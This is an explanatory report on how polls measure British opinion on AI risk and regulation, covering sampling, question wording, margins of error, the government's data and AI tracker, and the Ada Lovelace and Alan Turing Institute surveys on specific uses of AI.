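# British public opinion on AI risk and regulation

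## How polls measure opinion, and a short history of British AI policy

Since 2021 the British government has run a tracker survey on data and artificial intelligence (AI), which repeats the same questions at intervals to measure change. Research institutes, campaign groups and newspapers have added many other surveys. Their questions range from tools already in use, such as police facial recognition, to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Much of the political argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few large developers build. Large majorities tell pollsters they favour regulating AI, but very few people mention it when asked what matters most to the country. How to reconcile these findings depends partly on who answers polls and exactly what pollsters ask.

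### Who answers

A couple of thousand people can represent the whole adult population only if they resemble it, and random selection is the surest way to achieve that. NatCen, a social research institute, runs a probability panel. It recruits members through random-sample studies such as the British Social Attitudes survey, so nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of being invited. In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used this panel for a survey about AI. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* gives a response rate of 62% (3,513 of the 5,650 people invited). Only 222 of them answered by telephone, but an internet-only poll would miss people who don't answer surveys online, and their experience of AI may well differ from that of people who do. The 62% somewhat overstates participation because it leaves out everyone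 who refused the original study or declined to join the panel.

Most polls in the news come from opt-in panels, whose members have volunteered to answer questions online. The pollster chooses a sample of these volunteers that resembles the country's population. For example, the polling company YouGov used its panel to survey 2,911 UK adults about AI in December 2025 for Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights' *UK Compass*. This method is much quicker and cheaper than probability sampling, which selects people at random. An independent inquiry into the failure of the 2015 election polls concluded that probability sampling is more accurate, but acknowledged that cost and practical difficulty are obstacles to using it (University of Southampton, 2016).

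Pollsters then weight the results from either kind of panel. If people under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, each of them counts double. Weighting corrects only the imbalances that the pollster knows about and measures. This is a particular concern for polls about AI, because people who volunteer for online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education. If so, weighting by age and education would not remove the difference.

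Voting polls can be checked against election results every few years. The British Polling Council, the industry's association, calculates from past general elections that a poll has a 9 in 10 chance of landing within 4 points of a party's true support. Polls about AI can't be checked this way, so nobody can give an equivalent figure for them.

Some surveys cover Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales), while others cover the United Kingdom, which also includes Northern Ireland. The first survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), sampled over 4,000 adults in Britain, while their second, in 2024, covered the UK. The second survey covered six of the same AI uses as the first, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), so readers will naturally compare the two. The change of territory hardly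 affects that comparison, because Northern Ireland has just under 3% of the UK's population. Even if opinion there differed from opinion in Britain by 20 points, the UK figure would move by only about half a point.

### What the pollster asks

A prompted question gives people a list of possible answers. The 2024 survey used one to ask what would make people more comfortable with AI, and 72% chose laws and regulation, while 65% chose a right to appeal to a human against an AI's decision. Summaries can change the meaning of even a simple result like this. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports what people answered, whereas NatCen wrote in its summary that 72% support laws to regulate AI. These are different claims, though many of the same people would probably agree with both.

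An unprompted question leaves people to come up with their own answer. Every month Ipsos, a polling company, asks about a thousand adults in Great Britain, "What would you say is the most important issue facing Britain today?" It then asks what other important issues they see. Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026) explains that the interviews take place by telephone. AI enters the results only if a respondent mentions it. AI was not among the twelve leading issues in *Issues Index April 2026* (2026), the lowest of which was mentioned by 8% of respondents. Nor was it among the eleven leading issues in *Issues Index July 2026* (2026), where the lowest was mentioned by 11%.

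The choice between the two formats can greatly change the result. In April, 21% of Ipsos's respondents named the National Health Service (NHS) as an important issue. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the government's statistical agency, also surveyed adults in Great Britain that month, but let them select as many issues as they liked from a list. ONS (2026) reports that 80% selected the NHS. Very few people shown the NHS on a list will call it unimportant, and the same is probably true of the dangers of AI.

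Trade-off questions make people choose between two good things. NatCen's interviewees had to weigh AI systems that give more accurate decisions against systems whose decisions people can understand, and on the whole they preferred systems they could understand. Nearly a third (31%) wanted humans to make the decisions and explain them. The advantage of this format is that people must consider what they would give up. When someone simply says yes to safer AI, the pollster learns little about what that person would do if safety meant slower growth or worse public services. The weakness is that the pollster decides how large the sacrifice is, and may make it unrealistically large or small.

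Acquiescence is the tendency of some respondents to agree with whatever statement they see. YouGov tested it by randomly splitting a British sample into three groups and asking each about government help for Ukraine. In one group, 22% agreed when asked whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough. Adding "or disagree" to the question made no real difference (24%). But when YouGov asked whether the government was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, only 17% chose "too little". YouGov attributes the gap to acquiescence, though some of it may instead come from the third version's middle option, which the other two lacked.

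Slanted wording changed answers more in a second YouGov experiment, on the European Convention on Human Rights. When asked a neutral question, 20% of people wanted Britain to leave the convention. Among those shown a statement that Britain should leave so that it can control who enters the country, 38% agreed. A statement slanted the other way raised support for staying from 48% to 61%. YouGov chose the convention because it is complicated and most people have no strong prior view of it, which also seems true of AI regulation. If slanted wording can add 13 to 18 points to support for an AI measure too, a 55% majority could be due largely to the wording, but support of 85% or 90% would still be a majority with a neutral question.

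Panel quality also affects acquiescence. The standard test for acquiescence is to show some people a statement and others its opposite, and see whether the two sets of answers are consistent. In *Survey quality and acquiescence bias*, Ornstein ran this test on two online panels and found about a third as much acquiescence on the better one. His experiments concerned conspiracy theories and political misinformation, so the ratio may not hold for policy questions, but the result is a reason for caution with cheap online samples.

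Leaving out "don't know" answers can change a poll's headline. The British Polling Council's *A Quick Guide for Journalists* (2023) gives an example in which 60% of those with a view agree with a proposal. If 30% of the whole sample said "don't know", only 42% of everyone agreed. Something similar can happen in polls on AI. In September 2026 the research company Public First, working for the news outlet Politico, asked people in six countries, including Britain, whether to pause the development of more powerful AI or continue it. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% and support for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). At least 9% in every country therefore chose neither. Excluding them gives a pause a majority in all six countries, whereas support among all respondents only just passes half even where it is highest.

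### Salience

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people say matter most, and it is separate from support. The Ada Lovelace Institute has found 89% in favour of an independent regulator for AI. In spring 2026, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article by the sponsor of a private member's bill on AI, cited that figure as evidence that the public was ahead of the government. The public may have been ahead, but AI did not make Ipsos's list of important issues that April, so no more than about 8% of respondents can have named it.

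A person can sincerely want a regulator and still decide how to vote based on prices and immigration. A government may therefore lose few votes by ignoring the 89%, at least until something makes people think about AI more often. Many of the 89% may also never have considered the question before the pollster raised it, and such opinions are the most open to the wording effects that YouGov measured. The Ipsos question is a severe test, though, because AI has to compete with the economy and the health service. Plenty of laws that people would be angry to lose would also fail it.

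### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample will differ a little from the population by luck. The margin of error says by how much, usually at 95% confidence, which means that about 19 samples in 20 would land within it. For a percentage p (written as a fraction) in a simple random sample of n people, the margin is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

With 2,000 people and a result of 50%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/2000), or about ±2.2 points. For the same sample, the margin is largest at 50% and shrinks to about ±1.3 points at 10%.

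The margin of error grows slowly as samples get smaller, because it depends on the square root of n, but subgroups can be very small. A poll of 2,000 might contain 200 supporters of a smaller party, and the margin for them is about ±6.9 points. If they are compared with another group of 200, both figures can be off, so the gap has to exceed about 9.8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

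Two independent polls of 2,000 people each have a margin of error of 2.2 points, so the margin on the change between them is √2 × 2.2, or about 3.1 points. A rise in concern from 50% to 52% therefore can't be distinguished from noise. Sturgis and Kuha (2018) point out in *'New poll suggests…'* that the threshold for polls of 1,000 is 4.4 points, not the 3 points that newspapers tend to apply. The British Polling Council advises believing in a shift when several polls show it.

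All of these figures are too optimistic for real polls. Weighting widens the margin because the answers of a few heavily weighted people then count for a lot. For the 2,911 people in the *UK Compass* survey, the formula gives ±1.8 points, but Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights state a margin of ±2.7 after weighting, which is what a simple random sample of about 1,300 would give. The margin is wider presumably in part because they deliberately interviewed extra people from some ethnic minorities and marginal constituencies and then had to weight them down. Many pollsters don't adjust their margins for weighting. Public First, for example, stated a margin of ±2.2 for its samples of just over 2,000, which is what the formula gives without any adjustment.

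The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection, so it does not strictly hold for opt-in panels, whose members volunteer. Sturgis and Kuha call the usual margin a rule of thumb and recommend bootstrapping, in which a computer draws thousands of new samples from the poll's own respondents and records how much the result varies. They tried it on two YouGov polls that showed the Conservative lead over Labour growing by 3.8 points. The 95% range for that change ran from −1.4 to 9.1 points, so the lead may not have grown at all. Bootstrapping still captures only chance variation. If the panel's volunteers feel differently about AI from everyone else, all the new samples will have the same bias.

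### British AI policy from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, under a set of common principles, and proposed no new law. On 1 and 2 November 2023 it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and that month it founded the AI Safety Institute, which the next government renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Keir Starmer's government published a growth plan, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, in January 2025. On 20 July 2026 Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister without a general election. The government had still not produced an AI bill that September, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. In November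 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

Poll questions about government testing usually concern AISI, which tests the most powerful models before their release. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, but it is not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it cannot compel a company to hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Mondaq's summary reports that Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release.

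## The government's own surveys, 2021 to 2026

The Public Attitudes to Data and AI tracker is the longest official record of British opinion on AI. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit, started it in late 2021. The research company Savanta did the interviews for the first wave and for further waves in summer 2022, August 2023 and summer 2024. By the 2024 wave, the CDEI had become the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

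The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit describes the tracker as annual, but the government does not appear to have published a fifth wave. Its figures therefore stop a few weeks after the 2024 election, before the growth plan, the copyright dispute and the cyberattacks of 2026. Later official evidence comes from the ONS and a new DSIT survey, but neither continues the tracker's questions.

### Who took part

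In each wave Savanta interviewed more than 4,000 UK adults online, from opt-in panels, and weighted the answers by age, sex, ethnicity, region and social grade. CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI* (2022), the report on the first wave, says in a footnote that seven of the 4,257 online respondents gave their age as 100. CDEI left them in, though its later reports put the sample at 4,250. Seven people are too few to change the results, but they are a reminder that some volunteers answer online surveys carelessly. For the second wave Savanta turned away anyone who had answered the first, because they might have learned about the subject from the questionnaire, according to CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2022), the report on that wave.

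Savanta also telephoned about 200 "digitally excluded" adults in each wave to reach people who avoid the internet. Participants had to meet at least three of five conditions, such as not tending to use email or finding smartphones difficult. CDEI did not weight the first telephone sample, which had an average age of 71 and was entirely white. From the second wave, CDEI weighted the telephone interviews to match a Financial Conduct Authority survey's findings about digitally excluded people, and it warns against comparing these later interviews with the first wave.

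In 2024 Savanta interviewed extra people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. People in those nations made up 1,542 of the 4,947 online respondents. Weighting made them count as about 780, which slightly widens the margin of error for the UK-wide results.

The table gives the online results that CDEI and DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) make it possible to follow over time.

| | Dec 2021 | Summer 2022 | Aug 2023 | Summer 2024 |
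|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online interviews | 4,257 | 4,320 | 4,225 | 4,947 |
| Telephone interviews | 200 | 200 | 209 | 200 |
| Have heard of AI | 90% | 89% | 95% | 96% |
| Say they can explain it at least partly | 63% | 56% | 66% | 71% |
| Expect AI to be good for healthcare | – | 57% | 51% | 52% |
| Expect AI to be bad for their job opportunities | – | 34% | 43% | 40% |
| Trust the government to act in their interest | 40% | 33% | 31% | 38% |
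| Trust the NHS to act in their interest | 89% | 89% | 85% | 85% |

### December 2021 and summer 2022

In December 2021, nine in ten people had heard of AI, but only 13% said they could explain it in detail, and even that figure is probably too high. CDEI also asked whether people understood "neural turbines", a term it had made up to detect overconfidence. Londoners and people who felt confident online were more likely than others to claim they did. Three years later, DSIT found that a quarter of Londoners said they could explain AI in detail, more than in any other region. DSIT attributed this to the capital's technology industry, but part of the difference may be that Londoners are more willing to claim knowledge.

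When CDEI asked people for one word to describe how they felt about AI, they often wrote "robots", "future", "worry" or "scary". Most were comfortable with AI helping to choose search results (60%) or to decide whether a medical image called for a cancer referral (59%). Fewer were comfortable with it helping to choose job applicants (45%, with 49% uncomfortable) or to decide which prisoners to release early (38%, with 55% uncomfortable). CDEI had told them to imagine that a human would interpret the AI's recommendation, that the decision would be quicker, and that the developers had used data considered unbiased. Real systems often don't meet those conditions, so discomfort with them may have been higher.

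In summer 2022 CDEI asked people to rate AI's overall effect on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). It classed 16% of responses as positive (8 to 10), 58% as moderate (4 to 7) and 21% as negative (0 to 3). People were often hopeful on narrower questions. For example, 59% expected AI to make everyday tasks easier, but views were almost evenly split on its effect on jobs (33% positive, 34% negative) and on how fairly society treats people (29% positive, 28% negative).

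The tracker's best evidence on salience comes from the same wave, in which CDEI showed people a list of national issues and asked which mattered most. The economy got 57% and health 28%. Only 2% picked the way society uses data and AI, even though this question, unlike the Ipsos one, listed it as an option. The survey took place several months before the release of ChatGPT, so the figure may well be higher now.

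### August 2023

By the third wave, about nine months after ChatGPT came out, 34% of the public were using chatbots at least monthly in their personal lives. CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, the report on this wave, puts the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society at 25%, up from 20% a year earlier (21% in CDEI's original report on 2022). The share expecting a positive effect was 14%.

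Answers about specific effects shifted in the same direction, but by more. The share of people expecting a negative effect on jobs rose by 9 points, while the share expecting a positive effect fell from 33% to 22%. The share who thought AI would make everyday tasks easier fell from 59% to 52%. Views on fairness went from almost evenly split to 22% positive and 31% negative. In samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about 2 points.

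A tracker can also move for reasons other than chance. Between the first and second waves, the share who said they could explain AI fell from 63% to 56%. Public understanding is unlikely to have dropped that much in six months, so the two sets of volunteers more likely differed in some way that weighting didn't correct. If such differences can shift a result by 7 points, a rise of 4 or 5 points in pessimism needs some support from other evidence.

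More respondents said they could explain AI in 2023 than in 2022, and people who say this tend to be more optimistic about it. If the 2023 volunteers were simply more technical, the results should have become more optimistic. Instead they became less optimistic, which suggests that the change in mood was real.

People also chose more fearful words. They wrote "scary" 292 times in 2022 and 423 times in 2023, about 9% and 12% of valid answers. In 2023 it was the most common word even among people who expected AI to be good for society. Of these, 53 wrote "scary", 42 wrote "interest" and 31 wrote "excited". Another 140 people who wrote "scary" expected a negative effect, so more than half of those who wrote it must have given a middling score or none at all. CDEI labelled scores of 4 to 7 "neutral" in this wave, but many of these people were evidently uneasy.

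This was also the wave in which CDEI asked about risks to society. It began the question by stating that some people had suggested there may be risks from AI, then offered a list from which respondents could choose up to three as the greatest. The most frequent choices were:

- AI taking people's jobs (45%)
- a loss of human creativity and problem-solving skills (35%)
- humans losing control of AI (34%)
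- cybercrime and terrorism (23%)
- decisions that humans can't understand or explain (23%)
- bias leading to unfair outcomes (14%)

In a striking result for a government survey, 34% of the public put loss of human control among the top three risks. CDEI thought publicity about existential risk in the preceding months had probably played a part. Respondents were only ranking risks against each other, so the figure doesn't show how many expected humans to lose control. The other 66% weren't necessarily unworried, since someone could fear losing control and still choose three other risks.

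CDEI also ran an experiment on how people weigh risks against uses. It showed each respondent five pairs of imaginary AI systems and asked which system in each pair they preferred. Each system had a task, a benefit and a risk, which CDEI varied to calculate how much each one affected people's choices. The task accounted for 61% of the influence, the risk for 24% and the benefit for 15%. People liked AI that detects cancer in X-rays and disliked AI that marks homework or judges whether someone will repay a loan.

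Half of the sample saw a safeguard next to each risk, such as steps to keep personal information secure next to the risk of theft. Most of the risks swayed these people less. CDEI took this as evidence that safeguards can ease public concern, which seems fair for the individual risks. But the overall weight people gave to risk barely changed (from 24.1% to 23.8%). All the systems were also narrow tools, and someone who is relaxed about software that reads X-rays, provided it has a safeguard, may feel differently about a general-purpose model that can act on its own.

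### Did opinion turn positive in 2024?

Press coverage of the tracker showed a very large change in opinion within a year. In the August 2023 wave, 14% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on society, 25% a negative one and 58% a neutral one. UKAuthority, a news site about public-sector technology, ran the headline *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI*. A year later, 43% expected a positive effect, 33% a negative one and 20% a neutral one, and UKAuthority's headline was *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive about AI*.

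Most or all of that change came from DSIT's arithmetic. Respondents used the same scale from 0 to 10 in both years, but DSIT grouped their scores differently, as it explains in a footnote:

| Effect on society | Summer 2022 | Aug 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 16% (scores 8–10) | 14% (scores 8–10) | 43% (scores 6–10) |
| Neutral | 58% (scores 4–7) | 58% (scores 4–7) | 20% (score 5) |
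| Negative | 21% (scores 0–3) | 25% (scores 0–3) | 33% (scores 0–4) |

A score of 7 out of 10 for AI counted as neutral in 2023 and positive in 2024, while a score of 4 went from neutral to negative. The new groups are easier to defend because they are symmetrical around the scale's midpoint of 5. Under the old groups, a 3 was negative but a 7 was only neutral, so the old figures made the public look more pessimistic than it was.

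The two sets of results are compatible with no change in opinion. The negative share would rise from 25% to 33% without anyone changing their mind if 8% of people had given a score of 4, and the positive share would rise from 14% to 43% if 29% had given a 6 or a 7. With 20% at exactly 5, that is an ordinary spread of answers. But the published groups would also fit a real shift in either direction, because they show only that between 14% and 72% of people gave a score above 5 in 2023.

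Regrouping the answers from the summer 2022 telephone interviews raised the positive share by at least 35 percentage points. CDEI originally reported that 3% of the digitally excluded people who had heard of AI were negative and 68% were neutral, which leaves at most 29% who were positive. DSIT now gives the positive share for the same wave as 64%.

Other questions better show how opinion changed between 2023 and 2024. The share expecting AI to be good for healthcare went from 51% to 52%, and for education from 39% to 41%. The share expecting harm to job opportunities fell from 43% to 40%. If the public had become three times as optimistic about AI's effect on society, these figures would surely have moved more. Among the words people gave, "scary" rose again, from about 12% to 14% of valid answers, but "good" also rose, from 1.5% to 3.6%. Opinion was probably much the same in both years,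 though perhaps slightly less gloomy about work in 2024. The tracker's wave-on-wave data tables are a better starting point for a more exact answer than the headline groups.

CDEI's *The tide is changing* (2023), a post about the third wave, stressed that the method had stayed consistent so that results could be compared across years. DSIT kept the scale in 2024 but changed how it grouped the scores and did not regroup the 2023 online results, which made the two years much harder to compare. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI, Wave 4*, a summary sheet, does print the scores beside each label. Journalists could still draw opposite conclusions from the same results. Trendall (2024), in *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*, led with DSIT's own finding that concerns dominated public perceptions.

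In 2024 DSIT also reported that 39% of the online sample expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally and 29% a negative one. DSIT concluded that people were somewhat less sure of benefits for themselves than for society. More people were indeed neutral or didn't know when asked about themselves, but positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on both questions.

Digitally excluded people had almost the same views of AI's effect on society as the online sample (43% positive, 34% negative), but answered quite differently about its effect on them personally. Only 17% expected to benefit and 51% expected harm, with one in five giving the lowest possible score. DSIT bases this on just 77 interviews, so the margin of error is about 11 points, but the gap between 17% and 51% is too wide to be due to chance. This group seems to accept that AI may do the country some good,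 but expects to lose out personally.

### Regulation and trust

For the tracker's main question on regulation, respondents choose up to three areas in which they think it is important for governments to "carefully manage" AI. In summer 2022 they most often chose policing and healthcare (31% each), while 26% chose the military. In 2023, 29% chose healthcare, 27% the military and 25% banking and finance, and the 2024 figures were almost identical.

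The question shows where people want governments to focus, but not whether they want them to do more or less overall. The 29% figure for healthcare doesn't measure how many people want rules there. DSIT noted that fewer people had chosen healthcare, the police and social care since 2022, and suggested that confidence in the governance of AI in those services might be growing. That is possible, but because respondents could choose only three areas, growing worry about banks or self-driving cars would also reduce the number choosing other areas, even if nobody had become more confident about hospitals.

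The tracker also measures trust in organisations that hold people's data. In 2024, 85% trusted the NHS to act in their best interest, 67% trusted regulators, 38% trusted the government and 33% trusted social media companies. Trust in the government had risen by 7 points in a year. The most likely cause is the change of government, since DSIT's interviews began less than two weeks after Labour won the 2024 election. The rise is therefore not good evidence that people approved of anything ministers had done about AI.

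Trust in large technology companies depends a good deal on how the question is asked. In summer 2022, CDEI found that 57% of people trusted companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to act in people's best interest, down from 60% six months earlier. In 2024, DSIT had people choose between pairs of imaginary schemes for sharing anonymised personal data. They picked a scheme 76% of the time when the NHS received the data, but only 29% of the time when a big technology company did. The identity of the two organisations accounted for 73% of the influence on people's choices, and the safeguards for 15%. Respondents couldn't reject both schemes, so the experiment doesn't show how many would rather share nothing. Still, the results suggest that rules on how a company handles data will only partly reassure people who distrust the company.

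These questions are about data, and DSIT found that many people don't connect data with AI. In 2024, 71% knew little or nothing about how developers use data to train AI systems. People's trust in a company with their data may therefore be a poor measure of their trust in it to build powerful AI.

### Official surveys since the tracker

The ONS has asked adults in Great Britain to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. In June 2026, 38% saw more risks than benefits and 13% saw more benefits than risks. The remaining 49% took neither view.

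The ONS's 13% can't be compared with the 43% positive in the 2024 tracker to show a collapse in optimism, for much the same reason that the 2023 and 2024 figures can't be compared. DSIT counts a score of 6 out of 10 as positive, but a person who gives AI that score might easily decline to pick a side when the ONS asks them to weigh risks against benefits. The ONS figure is close to the 14% that CDEI found in 2023, when it counted only scores of 8 or more as positive. By mid-2026, people who thought the risks were greater outnumbered those who thought the benefits were greater by nearly three to one. Only earlier answers to the same ONS question could show how much of that gap is new.

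DSIT began another series in 2025/26, the Public Engagement Survey, which the research company Verian runs. It is a push-to-web survey, which directs people to answer online but also offers a paper questionnaire. DSIT invites everyone aged 16 or over in a household to take part. People who avoid the internet can answer on paper, so the survey doesn't need the separate telephone sample that the tracker used. DSIT describes the results as statistically representative national estimates.

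The new survey looks less promising as a source on opinion about AI risk. DSIT presents it as a source of official statistics on how adults engage with science and technology in their daily lives, not on what they fear or want the government to control. It also has no comparable earlier data. Some of its topics come from an older government study, the Participation Survey, but DSIT warns that differences in method and question design rule out a direct comparison. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports on a DSIT-supported Ipsos study that also set out to understand how people use AI in day-to-day life.

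### What the government has not asked

Loss of control appears once in the tracker's published results, on the 2023 list of risks, where one in three people picked it. CDEI did not report how likely people thought it was, how soon they expected it, or what they wanted done about it. The 2024 report gives no figure for it and mentions it only in DSIT's analysis of posts on X, some of which quoted industry figures who compared AI with nuclear weapons or warned of a threat to civilisation.

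The four reports also do not single out the companies that build frontier AI. Respondents could say whether they trusted "big technology companies", a label that covers online shops and office software as well as AI. None of the reports has a result on whether the government should test the most powerful models before release, whether developers should need a licence, or whether anyone should be able to stop a dangerous model. CDEI and DSIT also did not report how much economic growth people would give up for greater safety.

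Data breaches and biased algorithms were a sensible focus when CDEI designed the tracker in 2021. But by the fourth wave, the Bletchley summit, AISI and Labour's manifesto promise had made frontier AI a matter of government policy. Ministers who wanted to know what the public thought about any of these had to rely on other people's polls.

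## The Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute surveys

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 to study how data and AI affect society. The institute surveyed the public with The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, in late 2022 and again in late 2024. Both surveys used random samples, whereas the government's tracker relied on volunteers. They are the best evidence on what people think of the AI they might encounter in a hospital, a bank or a benefits office, but they cover frontier AI much less.

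### Why the surveys name each use

People may understand "AI" differently, so the ONS gives them a list of examples, including chatbots, self-driving vehicles and medical diagnostic tools, before asking whether AI will benefit them. In June 2026, 36% agreed that it would, 37% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 27% disagreed, up from 20% in August 2025. The question is a useful measure of the general mood, but someone who welcomes AI in cancer screening and dreads driverless cars has no good way to answer it.

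The two institutes instead described one use of AI at a time and asked people whether they had heard of it, how beneficial they thought it would be and how concerned they were about it. Benefit and concern were separate questions, so people could report high levels of both. They then picked specific benefits and concerns from lists.

To compare uses, the institutes calculated a net benefit score. They coded each answer about benefit from 0 ("not at all beneficial") to 3 ("very beneficial"), coded concern in the same way, and subtracted concern from benefit. For example, someone who finds driverless cars fairly beneficial (2) but is very concerned about them (3) scores −1. Scores can range from −3 to +3, and the published score is the average for everyone who answered both questions.

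An average near zero can hide very different opinions, because a person who sees great benefits and great dangers scores 0, as does a person who sees neither. The institutes also left out anyone who answered "don't know", so the scores for obscure uses come only from people who gave a view.

Some respondents probably formed those views while taking the survey. In 2022 just 19% of people had heard of AI that assesses claims for welfare benefits, so most respondents were reacting to the description on their screen. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's report on the first survey, they read that many applications would go forward only once the computer had marked them as eligible. The description of robotic care assistants was more reassuring and mentioned that a human carer would be on call. Different descriptions might have produced noticeably different scores.

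### The two samples

For the first survey, the research company Kantar interviewed 4,010 adults in Great Britain from its own probability panel in November and December 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks after the interviews began, although people often describe the survey as having taken place before the release. Few respondents can have known much about ChatGPT.

The first survey covered 17 uses of AI, from robotic vacuum cleaners to autonomous weapons. To keep the questionnaire to about 20 minutes, Kantar asked each person about only nine of them, so most results come from about 2,000 people. This made it hard to study minorities. Only 90 respondents were Black, and about half of those would have answered the questions on police facial recognition. In a later presentation, the Ada Lovelace Institute said it redesigned the survey partly because minority voices were being lost.

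The second survey, of 3,513 UK adults on NatCen's panel, therefore covered only eight uses but asked everyone about all of them. Six came from the first survey. The two new ones were mental health chatbots and general-purpose large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The institutes dropped autonomous weapons, among other uses, although 71% of people had been concerned about them in 2022, almost as many as about driverless cars (72%).

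NatCen also interviewed extra people from groups that surveys often miss. The final sample included 1,319 people on low incomes (a household income of £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size), 962 with low digital skills, 433 Asian people and 198 Black people. In the national results, weighting reduced these groups to their share of the population.

The institutes had wanted at least 380 respondents from each minority group. NatCen had only 353 Black people on its panel, invited all of them, and got answers from 198. The margin of error for a group of that size is about 7 points, before allowing for weighting. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warns that people with few digital skills are probably still underrepresented, because NatCen knew little about its members' access to technology when it chose whom to invite.

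### What people thought of each use in 2024

The table shows the results for six of the eight uses.

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Thought it beneficial | Were concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| General-purpose LLMs | 61% | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing welfare eligibility | 18% | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% |
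| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |

The other two were AI that estimates the risk of cancer from a scan and AI that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. People saw more benefit than concern in both. Cancer detection had the highest net benefit score of all (1.34), and 86% thought it beneficial. The benefit people chose most often from the list was earlier detection (85%), but 64% worried that doctors would rely too heavily on the technology instead of using their own judgement.

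Police facial recognition came second, with a score of 1.17. Most people thought it would find wanted criminals and missing persons faster (89%) and more accurately than officers could (66%). But over half worried that it would lead to false accusations (54%) or collect personal information that could end up with third parties (56%).

The extra interviews were useful on police facial recognition, which concerned 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, compared with 39% of the whole public. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. More than 60% of each group feared false accusations. But 80% of each group thought LLMs beneficial, compared with 63% of the public, so they are not simply more suspicious of AI in general.

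Using AI to assess welfare eligibility most clearly separates people who might be subject to a system from those who probably won't be. Overall, 52% thought AI would be faster than welfare officers, but 60% thought it would be less able to take account of individual circumstances. Black people were more concerned about this use than average (71% against 59%). People on low incomes gave lower net benefit scores than others for most of the eight uses, even after the institutes allowed for differences in age, education and digital skills.

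Driverless cars were the least popular use. Although 63% thought they would make travel easier for people who have difficulty driving, 69% expected them to be unreliable and 66% thought it would be hard to know who was responsible for a mistake. Only 34% believed they would cause fewer accidents than human drivers. Lack of awareness doesn't explain the opposition, since 93% had heard of driverless cars.

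People's views of chatbots depended on what the chatbots were for. General-purpose LLMs scored 0.38, while mental health chatbots scored −0.56. Half the public thought a mental health chatbot would offer faster support, but 68% feared that it would isolate people by replacing human contact, and 62% that it would give misleading and potentially harmful advice. A third expected a chatbot that felt human to help prevent isolation.

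About 7% of respondents had used a mental health chatbot. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimates that this is roughly two million people, but 7% of the UK population figure it cites is nearly five million, and 7% of adults alone would still be well over two million.

Far more people had used a general-purpose LLM (40%), mostly to search for answers and recommendations. When asked about the drawbacks, 66% said that LLMs would weaken users' own problem-solving or critical thinking, 50% that training data would make them biased, and 47% that people would use them to generate offensive or harmful content. Another 45% cited copyright infringement, and 42% cited job cuts.

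The list did not include loss of human control, cyberattacks or help with making weapons. Respondents could write in another concern, but only 5% did. The 47% who were concerned about LLMs may therefore have had ordinary worries in mind, and the figure does not measure how many people fear the most powerful models. People with few digital skills were less likely than average to be concerned about LLMs (38%), but also much less likely to think them beneficial (41%), probably because many had not formed a view.

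### What changed between 2022 and 2024

For the six uses of AI in both surveys, the share of people who saw a benefit stayed much the same. It fell from 88% to 86% for cancer detection and rose from 86% to 91% for police facial recognition. Concern grew, with the largest rise for welfare eligibility, from 44% to 59%. In 2022 benefit and concern were evenly balanced for this use, with an average score of 0.04, but by 2024 concern clearly outweighed benefit. The average score for robotic care assistants also went from positive to slightly negative (−0.07).

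The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that concern rose for all six uses, whereas NatCen reports a rise for every use except driverless cars. Concern about driverless cars went from 72% to 75%. With about 2,000 answers in the first survey and 3,500 in the second, a change of 3 points is close to what chance could produce.

The specific concerns people selected partly suggest why attitudes changed. For police facial recognition, the share worried about personal information reaching third parties rose from 38% to 56%. The same worry rose by 15 points for welfare eligibility and 13 points for cancer detection. Concern about job cuts rose by 7 to 12 points for every use where both surveys listed it. The share worried about false accusations by police systems stayed at 54%, and the share who thought those systems would discriminate more than officers do stayed at 15%. People had apparently become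 more worried about their data and about jobs, but no more doubtful that facial recognition works.

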